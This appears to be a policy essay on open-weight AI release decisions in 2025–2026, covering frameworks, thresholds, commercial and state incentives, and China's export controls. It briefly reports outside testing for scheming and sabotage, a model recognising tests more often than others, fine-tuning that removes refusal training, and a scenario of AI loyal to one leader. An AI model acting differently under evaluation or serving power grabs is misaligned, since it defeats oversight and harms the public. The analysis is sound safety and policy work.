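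A company can also rewrite its policy. Anthropic's went through nine numbered versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions strengthened oversight, while one in May 2025 narrowed the range of insiders the company had to protect its weights against. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it means that a threshold written today may no longer be in force when a model offers a decisive advantage, and the company that would gain from the advantage may be the one revising the text.

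The commitments on open weights are also one-sided. Meta may deploy a moderate-risk model, but it can do so in its own products without releasing the weights, and it reserves the right to consider factors other than catastrophic risk. DeepSeek goes further by committing to open weights in general, but it does not guarantee the release of any particular model. A developer can therefore keep its best model private for commercial reasons even if the model passes every safety test.

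## How thresholds have worked in actual release decisions

One reply to the argument against relying on open weights is that thresholds usually don't stop developers from publishing the models that worry them, so open models will keep improving whatever the safety frameworks require. Three release decisions from 2025 and 2026 offer some support for this. OpenAI and Thinking Machines published weights after concluding that their models added little to what people could already download. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026, when it could not rule out that the model would help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it published the weights of a later version in October. Meta's threshold may have delayed an open release, but it did not prevent one.

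### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, the day after it revised its safety framework. Muse Spark was proprietary, unlike Meta's earlier Llama models. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, rated the model's chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards. Meta chose this rating as a precaution because its tests had not shown that the model would contribute to an attack but could not rule it out. It rated the risks from hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, Muse Spark succeeded in 65% of its attempts, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

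Meta then made Muse Spark refuse dangerous requests, and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users' behavior over time. With these safeguards, Meta lowered the model's risk rating to moderate or below and released it as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The assistant refused 98% of the requests in the biology test BioTIER, where Meta's framework suggests a minimum of 80%.

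That score applies to the hosted assistant. If Meta had published the weights, people could have run the model without the detection and monitoring. Outside testers also found a handful of jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them in the assistant before launch, but it could not have fixed them in copies on other people's computers.

Under its own framework, then, Meta could not have published these weights without finding safeguards that would keep working after release. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a threshold being an obstacle to open weights. It is less clear whether the threshold changed Meta's decision, because Meta may also have had commercial reasons to withhold the weights of the first model in a new family.

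The next version came closer to the thresholds or went further past them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 9, could not rule out a high pre-safeguard rating in cybersecurity either.

Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was distilled from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Verdict reported that Meta had assessed it for open-weight release in all relevant categories. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower but marks the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control as "inferred", presumably because it relied on what it knew about other models instead of rerunning every test.

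Zuckerberg promised on the same day to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, but the promise did not cover later models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, it would not say whether it would later release the weights.

The promised weights came out on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, and Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far.

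### What changed between April and October

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions one change to the model itself, which was additional safety training. Meta added this training because open weights raise concerns of their own, and it reports strong safeguards in every category it measured.

Safety training of this kind mostly teaches a model to refuse, and fine-tuning can undo that. Meta encourages people to fine-tune Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch announced tools for this on release day. Meta's April framework called for testers to retrain a model in the dangerous subject before Meta published its weights. The model's release announcement does not mention such a test, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

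Meta may also have changed its standard. It evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which in April was called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and says the model met the thresholds for release. In the announcement, Meta does not explain whether anything besides the name changed, or how dangerous it considered the model before safeguards.

Other developers had also published much stronger models by then. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model Reflection AI had announced but not yet published, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in July and Z.AI GLM-5.3 in August. Anyone who judged Muse Spark Open by what it added to these models would have found less to worry about than they would have in April.

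The extra training alone is unlikely to explain the decision. If version 1.2 was at least as capable as version 1.1 and the thresholds had not changed, the training would have had to reduce a possibly high risk to a moderate one, even against people determined to undo it. Meta may have found a way to do this, decided after a closer look at the danger that the earlier rating was too cautious, or relaxed its standard.

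Under its April framework, Meta could consider whether an attacker could get enough computing power to run a model. That obstacle to misuse had become smaller, because Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Those computers are still expensive for a household, but a small company or a well-funded criminal could afford them.

The release also helps distinguish two policies that looked alike in 2025: publishing whatever is slightly behind the best model, and refusing to publish anything above a fixed level of danger. Meta opened version 1.2 six weeks after releasing version 1.3, even though the versions before 1.2 had probably already reached the high level without safeguards. This looks more like the first policy, under which models are opened after a delay. But one release is weak evidence of a lasting policy, because Meta has refused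 to commit to opening version 1.3.

Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised soon. Its report on the original Muse Spark was also late, dated 20 days after that model's launch. The delay matters more this time because Meta cannot withdraw the weights if outsiders find a problem in the report.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

To find out more directly what people might do with published weights, five OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They called the method malicious fine-tuning and described it in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

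For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a good score. The model could browse the web during this training. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

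The researchers then compared the altered gpt-oss with existing closed and open models. It performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas, so the company could infer that the altered model was below the threshold too. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

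On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already free to download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts.

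OpenAI's o3 had already reached the level of virology skill that worried the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so being weaker than o3 was limited reassurance. OpenAI had set its threshold above that level, which meant a model could be nearly as good as o3 and still pass.

Malicious fine-tuning is a much better test of open weights than counting how often a model refuses, but it measures only what one team could get out of a model with the methods of the time. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can still retrain it with better data and techniques in 2027. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

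The threshold did not force OpenAI to withhold anything in this case. The company had built an open model weaker than its best closed one, and testing confirmed that it fell below the threshold. If OpenAI always does this, its open models will pass until even its weaker models become dangerous.

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models in a similar way in 2026, and relied more heavily on outsiders. Four organisations had access before release:

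| Outside tester | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that would break Thinking Machines' rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

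Only FAR.AI's work concerned the weapons and hacking abilities for which most frameworks set thresholds. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. This affects how far the other results can be trusted, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Meta then investigated and found some effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of those three concerned dangerous abilities.

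Thinking Machines also ran its own tests of what the models knew about weapons and hacking, whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings, and how they responded to harmful requests in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models. A separate study fine-tuned the models to bring out the worst they could do. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

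Inkling did not exceed existing models in dangerous abilities, but the company did not consider that enough. It also asked whether the model would make an existing ability easier to use, for instance because it can work with images and audio or because people can customise it easily. This second test is sensible because a model that is no better at biology than its rivals could still be more useful to an amateur who can show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

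OpenAI compared gpt-oss both with other open models and with its own threshold. Thinking Machines based its decision on Inkling mainly on the comparison with other open models. That comparison can show that Inkling is about as dangerous as the models people already have, but Inkling would pass even if all of those models were very dangerous.

### How each release raises the baseline

A developer that judges its model by marginal risk usually compares it with the best open model available. When the developer publishes a slightly better model, that model becomes the baseline for the next developer.

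Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the best open model. Developers A and B each publish a model only if it raises this success rate by at most 2 percentage points. Developer C has no such rule.

| Release | Developer | Novices who succeed with the model | Rise over the best open model | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | A | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
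| 2 | B | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | C | 24% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 4 | A | 26% | 2 points | 16 points |
| 5 | B | 28% | 2 points | 18 points |

A may have had its second model ready before C published anything. It would then have been 12 points above the best open model, and A would have kept it private. After C's release it is only 2 points above, so A can publish it under the same policy, which means that one developer without limits can loosen everyone else's limits.

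Even without C, A and B would reach 28% after nine releases if they took turns, and neither would ever break its rule. C's release only gets them there sooner.

Evaluators also have a good deal of freedom in choosing the baseline. Meta's April report compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on what it calls bottleneck tests, which are meant to measure the more dangerous abilities that an attacker would need:

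| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

In biology, Muse Spark added nothing over open model A but scored twice as high as model B. In chemistry, it scored higher than all three comparison models. Someone who wanted to publish Muse Spark in April could have cited the biology comparison with model A, while an opponent could have cited the chemistry results.

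Meta's written thresholds are fixed, so these comparisons did not determine its rating. They could still influence a close decision, but they go out of date quickly. In the same report, Meta compared Muse Spark's skill at manipulating people into giving up access or information with that of open models including Kimi K2.5, which was 3.3 points behind. By October, Moonshot had published a newer model, Kimi K3.

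A rising baseline weakens the premise that developers withhold everything above some level. As long as somebody publishes a better model, developers who judge by marginal risk can release comparable ones, and open models keep some of their value as a check on the leader. But the least cautious developer then determines how much risk the others accept, and the public is exposed to the dangers that the thresholds were supposed to prevent.

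### Whether small steps add up

One objection is that many small increases add up to a large one. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt the task in the example. Ten succeed at the start and 28 after the fifth release. A and B can each truthfully say that none of their models added more than two successes a year, but together they added eight of the extra 18.

After C's release, A can reasonably defend releasing its own model. 24 of the 100 novices will succeed whatever A does, and withholding A's model would prevent only two more successes. Withholding it would also leave people who want to resist a powerful company or government with a worse model. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure if A wants to know what its own decision will change.

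But that answer is weaker for the first two releases, when A and B were raising the baseline themselves. It also assumes that A cannot affect C's behaviour. If C judges its own models against the best open one, every model A publishes makes C's next release look safer. A may therefore cause more harm by raising the baseline than through the people who use its model.

DeepSeek's requirement to record cumulative as well as marginal risk is meant to address this. An evaluator of A's second model would record both that it adds two points over the best open model and that open models have added 16 points since the start. The 16-point total might make a committee hesitate even if the two-point increase would not.

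A developer could count cumulative risk in two ways, and both have drawbacks. If A counts only its own releases, its total is four points, and it can ignore the ten that C added. If A counts everyone's releases, it may have to withhold a nearly harmless addition because of the risk C added, while C keeps releasing models. A would then protect very few people and lose customers to C.

Keeping a record also affects release decisions only if there is a limit on the total. DeepSeek's red lines could supply that limit, but the company puts no numbers on them. The starting point matters too, because OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 includes every later increase, while a record begun in December 2026 would count only increases beyond the models already available then.

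Cumulative limits would work better if developers all used the same ones. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* points out that public bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available. However, these bodies have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them. For now each developer chooses its own baseline and can change it when a competitor publishes a better model.

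## Why some developers and states may keep releasing

A safety framework restrains only the company that adopts it. If even one capable developer publishes the weights of a model that the others would withhold, the fifth premise of the argument against relying on open weights is false. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, came close to doing this twice in 2026. Whether developers keep releasing weights depends on what they gain from it, which may change as they catch up with the leader, and on what their governments allow.

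### Moonshot's Kimi releases

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on July 16, 2026. It promised the weights for July 27 on a countdown page (Hugging Face, *Upcoming release*, 2026) and released them as promised. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* puts its scores on popular benchmarks close to those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its software, including tools for running AI agents at scale, so other developers can learn from its methods as well as use the model.

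K3.1 Pro followed on October 23, and Moonshot published the weights on November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as the company's flagship. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot made it by giving K3 a second round of training, with much more computing power than before, after cutting hacking material from the data.

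How close K3.1 Pro comes to the best American models depends partly on who tests it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well AI agents complete realistic programming tasks, Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that the model scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Alibaba reports 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 and only 59.6 for Opus 5.5 on the same test. By either company's scores, anyone with enough hardware can download a model that rivals what the leading companies sell for this kind of work. These comparisons exclude any models those companies have not released.

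Moonshot may already have published a model, K3, that exceeds Meta's risk threshold for releasing weights. In April, Meta rated the chemical and biological risk of its original Muse Spark as high before safeguards, which under its framework was an obstacle to publishing the weights. K3 is probably more capable overall than Muse Spark, but general benchmarks are a poor guide to skill in chemistry or biology, so K3 might still fall below Meta's threshold.

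Moonshot made separate promises to publish K3 and K3.1 Pro. By keeping them, it showed that it follows through on releases it has announced, but neither promise obliges it to publish its next model.

### Which developers have limited themselves

Developers range from companies with written limits to companies that seem to decide one model at a time.

| Developers | What limits the release of weights | What could lead them to publish anyway |
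|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Written frameworks that call for safeguards against severe risks | Safeguards that survive release, or a rewritten framework |
| DeepSeek | Tiers based on other companies' models, with red lines | A stronger model from a rival |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | A framework it co-wrote, under which developers suspend release in the red zone | A finding that even altered versions pose an acceptable risk |
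| Reflection AI, Thinking Machines | Comparison with the open models that already exist | A bolder release by someone else |
| Alibaba, Moonshot | Decisions about individual models, and training data with attack material removed | Commercial advantage |
| Amazon, Mistral, Nvidia | The industry's July letter, which they signed, sets no limit | Commercial advantage, since the letter promises no release either |

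Companies that signed the letter may still have stricter policies of their own, so Amazon, Mistral and Nvidia may be less free to release models than their place in the table suggests. Moonshot is the developer most likely to publish what others withhold, because it recently did so with a model near the frontier.

Other Chinese companies are building models of similar size. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Prothom Alo, July) repeated a Reuters report that MiniMax was developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Meituan, best known for food delivery, had a model with 1.6 trillion. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, one of these companies might take its place.

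But a developer that publishes voluntarily can stop. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer complain that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so businesses cannot plan around the next one. Moonshot's releases are also voluntary and one-off, so they pose the same problem.

### What a company gains by giving weights away

Training a leading model is so expensive that a company that gives one away usually expects to earn the money back somehow.

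A company whose models trail the best can win users by releasing its weights for free. Few people will pay for the fifth-best model from an unknown firm, but many will try it for free, and some will later pay the developer to run it for them. Moonshot also used the licence for its earlier K2 model to advertise, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. It sold access to K3 for 11 days, and to K3.1 Pro for 12, before anyone else could host them. It also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast.

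This motive weakens as a developer catches up. Suppose the developer earns $10 from each customer if it keeps the weights private, but $6 if it publishes them, because rival hosts force its prices down.

| Developer's position | Profit with private weights | Profit with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Well behind the leader | 1 million customers × $10 = $10 million | 2 million customers × $6 = $12 million |
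| Level with the leader | 5 million customers × $10 = $50 million | 4 million customers × $6 = $24 million |

While the company is behind, it gains more from the extra customers than it loses from the lower price. Once it catches up, people will pay for its model anyway, and free copies mostly help its competitors. The numbers are invented, but any developer that makes its money by selling access should at some point start to earn more by withholding its model than by releasing it.

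A follower might also run out of money before it gets that far. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight developers report trouble raising capital because investors doubt that a company can profit from a model it gives away.

Companies that sell chips have a more durable motive. Any company with servers can offer an open model, and Gupta, Fuller and Speer explain that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If a customer spends $100 on a closed model, perhaps $60 is the developer's margin and $40 pays for computing. With an open model, nearly all of the $100 might pay for computing, or the customer might spend less and use the model more. Nvidia would gain in both cases, even if the free model were the best in the world.

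That makes a chip seller the company most likely to release the most capable model openly, if it had one. But doing so could hurt its chip sales, because the leading closed developers buy enormous numbers of chips and might buy fewer if free models took away their income. If its model were far ahead of everyone else's, the chip seller might also earn more by using the model itself than by releasing it to sell more hardware.

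Cloud companies have less to gain than chip sellers from releasing open weights, because rival clouds can host the same model and customers will go to whichever is cheapest. Keeping a model exclusive brings those customers to the company's own servers.

Finally, a company might publish weights to push down a competitor's prices. If it earns its money from something else, such as advertising or shopping, it can afford to give away a model that a competitor needs to sell. The free model can be worse than the competitor's best, as long as it is good enough that customers refuse to pay much more for the better one. The motive ends when the company starts to depend on model sales itself, because free weights would then undercut its own product.

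A company can undercut a rival by charging less or by publishing its model's weights. Publishing keeps the rival's prices down for longer, because the company can reverse a price cut but cannot withdraw published weights.

### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026, without releasing its weights, and customers can use the model only through Alibaba's own cloud and apps. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised to open smaller versions soon and described the new model as near the top of coding benchmarks. This looks like the profit example, in which a company closes its best model as it approaches the lead.

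*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the decision to withhold the weights with Alibaba's earlier open flagships, but Alibaba had only recently begun opening its largest models. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line whose weights Alibaba published. Alibaba had previewed the model and promised its weights three days after Moonshot launched K3. It may have opened that model mainly to answer a competitor, and returned to its usual practice in November.

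Qwen4-Max was also not clearly near the lead. It came first in four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. It scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, against 74.2 for Opus 5.5, but its score of 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 18.7 points behind Kimi K3.1. People had been able to download K3.1 Pro for 12 days, so Alibaba withheld a model that was weaker on that test than one already freely available.

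Commercial motives could explain Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights at least as well. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with the previous model to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba had published the weights, every competing cloud could have offered the same saving. By keeping them, Alibaba could cut its input price by 25% and remain the only seller.

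Fear of misuse may have played a part, although Alibaba had already removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The Chinese government may also have had an influence. Alibaba was among the companies that discussed limits on overseas access with the authorities in July, and the model is large enough to fall under the export controls Beijing proposed a month before the launch.

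Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max in August but kept Qwen4-Max closed three months later. This is weak evidence that companies close their models when they near the lead, and better evidence that open release can end abruptly for reasons that have little to do with a capability threshold.

### What states gain and what they risk

Governments have their own reasons to want open models, and a developer that would otherwise stop might continue with their support.

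A country gains influence abroad when people everywhere use its models. Developers who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, according to Gupta, Fuller and Speer, who worry that these companies are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. Chinese officials value the prestige. Two days after Moonshot launched K3, the Beijing Municipal Government advertised it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

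Open weights may suit China especially well because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. A company short of chips would struggle to serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres. If it publishes the weights, those customers can run the model on hardware they already have.

Other governments want independence from foreign suppliers. The US order of June 12 showed how quickly they could lose access to a hosted model. It applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

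Resilience is a related motive, because when thousands of organisations hold copies of a model, no single fire, bankruptcy or government order can disable them all. But a country can get most of this benefit from a year-old model, so resilience gives its government little reason to support releasing the most capable models. The countries with the greatest need for independence mostly cannot build frontier models, and depend on American or Chinese companies to publish them.

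The risks of release grow as models improve, and a criminal can use a Chinese model against a Chinese power station as easily as against an American one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing, and that the commerce ministry wants to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Chinese companies meanwhile tried to develop their own versions of Mythos. A government might want such a model for its own security services but not want it released publicly.

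A country whose AI models trail its rival's gives away little military advantage by publishing its best one. If it moves ahead, each release gives away part of its lead. A state's reasons to support open release therefore weaken at about the same point as a company's.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or restricted, 23 of them in AI. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out three conditions for large models. A model falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of them:

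- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The ranking matters most for open-weight models at the frontier. Even if developers make models smaller and cheaper to train, any model that could check the leader will always be among the ten best, so the Chinese government would have a say over the Chinese models on that list.

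The draft treats different ways of sharing a model very differently:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Has already published the weights | Exempt, because the technology is public |
| Exports open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Installs an unpublished, restricted model on servers abroad | Restricted |
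| Exports the core technology of a model trained on the state's core data | Banned |

K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters but are exempt because their weights are public. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below the limit at 1.6 trillion, but the ranking condition would cover it if its weights were not also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the size limit too, and gets no exemption because it is closed.

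The exemption protects models that are already public but does less for new ones, which are not public until their developers release them. The simplified licence suggests that the government expects to approve such releases in advance, and the government has already begun to register some. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

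Only a check before publication is likely to work. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they release the weights. A licence would give Beijing such a chokepoint, where it could let releases through for years and then block a single dangerous model. China has recently shown that it will intervene in individual cases. In April it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, although Meta had agreed to pay at least $2 billion.

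So far the draft has not stopped open-weight releases. Developers have had to register certain transfers since October 16, but Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro on November 4. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

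China's ban on exporting some technologies is firmer. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban covers AI agents for national defence and core government work. Those are the systems a state would use to dominate others, and the ones it was already least likely to publish.

### The American debate

Beijing and Washington are both considering how much to restrict access to Chinese models, whether abroad or in the United States. Trivium China, a research firm, described the two governments in July as squeezing "from opposite ends of the pipeline". The Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Sanctions could deprive Moonshot of American customers and so weaken its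 reason to publish its next model.

Some Americans would rather compete by releasing better open models. Hedlin wants the federal government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only if their open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Developers would then earn money directly from publishing weights, which would address the problem that ends most commercial motives for release. The leading closed companies could also sell other American developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

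The leading companies have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they work together against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese rivals. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that, in return, the companies should have to publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule. According to their brief, the leading companies do not now open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

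Either plan could make open release more reliable. But Hedlin's payments depend on safety standards, and the trade requires a model to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. A model above the threshold would presumably fail either test, so developers would keep it and the public would get a steady supply only of models below the threshold.

American open models could lead to tighter limits. Hedlin argues that if both countries develop frontier open models, they will find it easier to agree on safety standards for such models because their commitments will be comparable. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI. If they agreed to ban publishing the weights of models above a certain level, the two countries most able to supply those models would stop releasing them at the same time.

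### How likely a release at the highest level is

It takes only one developer to publish a model, so the number of capable developers matters a great deal. If n developers can build a model at some new level, and each independently has a chance p of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each has a 30% chance of publishing. Because the leader keeps improving, the table also gives the chance that somebody publishes at each of four new levels in a row.

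| Developers able to build the model | Chance that someone publishes it | Chance at all four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 48% |
| 2 | 51% | 7% |
| 1 | 30% | 1% |

Even if each developer is unlikely to publish, a release can be probable when there are enough of them. The 48% chance of releases at four levels in a row is probably too low, because a company that has published once is more likely to do it again. But the calculation also assumes that developers decide independently, and the leading open developers may not. If all five were Chinese and there was a 50% chance that Beijing would permanently bar them all from publishing, the chance of a release would fall from 83% to 42%, and the chance of four in a row from 48% to 24%.

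Over the next year, developers seem likely to keep releasing open-weight models somewhat behind the best closed ones. Several Chinese companies can build such models, most of those companies still have commercial reasons to release them, and China's draft leaves room for open releases.

An open release that matches the leader's best model is much less likely, and becomes less likely as models grow more dangerous. A company in the lead no longer needs free weights to attract customers, and its government has a lead to protect. The companies that still have reason to publish are mostly followers, so their models will trail the leader's even if nobody stops them from publishing. The main exceptions would be a chip seller that had trained a frontier model, or a government that paid for publication and accepted the risk. Neither has yet released a model that matches the leader's best, and a government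 able to fund one would give up a military advantage by publishing the weights.

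## Whether misuse thresholds cover the abilities that give power

Withholding a model affects the balance of power only if the model helps its owner dominate others. The third premise of the argument against relying on open weights is that the abilities that give a decisive advantage are above the threshold for withholding. But developers chose their thresholds mainly with terrorists, criminals and runaway AI in mind, and taking over a country requires different abilities from killing many of its people.

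### What developers test for and what a coup would take

Most safety frameworks have thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI that escapes human control. Anthropic also has one for AI research, and DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy covers harmful manipulation. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought instead considered in which areas AI that surpassed the best human experts would help a few people seize a state.

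| Ability | How it could help someone seize power | Place in developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Taking control of robots and weapons that the army already uses | Most have a threshold |
| Weapons development | Building autonomous weapons without workers who might raise the alarm | Thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| AI research | Pulling further ahead, and hiding loyalty to one person in later models | Some have a threshold |
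| Persuasion | Producing propaganda | A few cover manipulation |
| Strategic planning | Planning a political campaign, or finding legal weaknesses in a constitution | Outside the usual thresholds |
| Public administration | Running a government without officials who might refuse orders | Outside the usual thresholds |

The frameworks and Forethought's list overlap on hacking but only partly on weapons, because drones and combat robots would be more useful in a coup than a pathogen. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening, so a modest number of autonomous weapons might be enough.

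AI that can do the work of public administration could help a leader concentrate power, because even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an illegal order. Forethought considers such refusal a crucial check on power, and worries that AI systems loyal to one person could remove it. In one of its scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal.

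A large staff can protect against abuses of power because any member might expose them. Suppose a security ministry needs 20,000 people to read a country's private messages, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a journalist. Somebody is then practically certain to talk within a year. If AI does the reading and 200 people supervise it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The AI only has to read as well as an ordinary official and never object.

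### Why tests on amateurs miss this

Developers often measure danger by how much a model helps people with little training. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task without a model and 25% can with it. For virologists already employed by a government, the success rate might rise from 95% to 96%. The model would be seriously dangerous if novices could use it, but it would hardly make the government more powerful.

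The results would be reversed for the model that reads messages. A test on novices would show no uplift, because a novice has no access to other people's messages. The ministry has access to everyone's messages, so the model gives it the work of nearly 20,000 people.

Misuse tests also focus on people who break the law. A government that automates its police may be acting legally, at least at first, and a company that automates its lobbying almost certainly is. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling, but asked none of them to estimate what a security ministry could do with the model.

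In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei warned of a secretly trained Chinese model that the army would use in drones and the security ministry would use for surveillance and repression. A developer could thoroughly test whether such a model helps amateurs do harm and still learn almost nothing about the dangers he described.

### Two ways a threshold can go wrong

A misuse threshold can lead a developer to withhold a model that gives its owner little political power, or to publish one that gives a great deal.

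| | Gives its holder much political power | Gives its holder little political power |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers would withhold the weights** | A model that breaks into government networks and military systems | A model that helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus |
| **Developers could publish the weights** | A model that automates surveillance, administration or military planning | A model that translates letters and summarises patient records |

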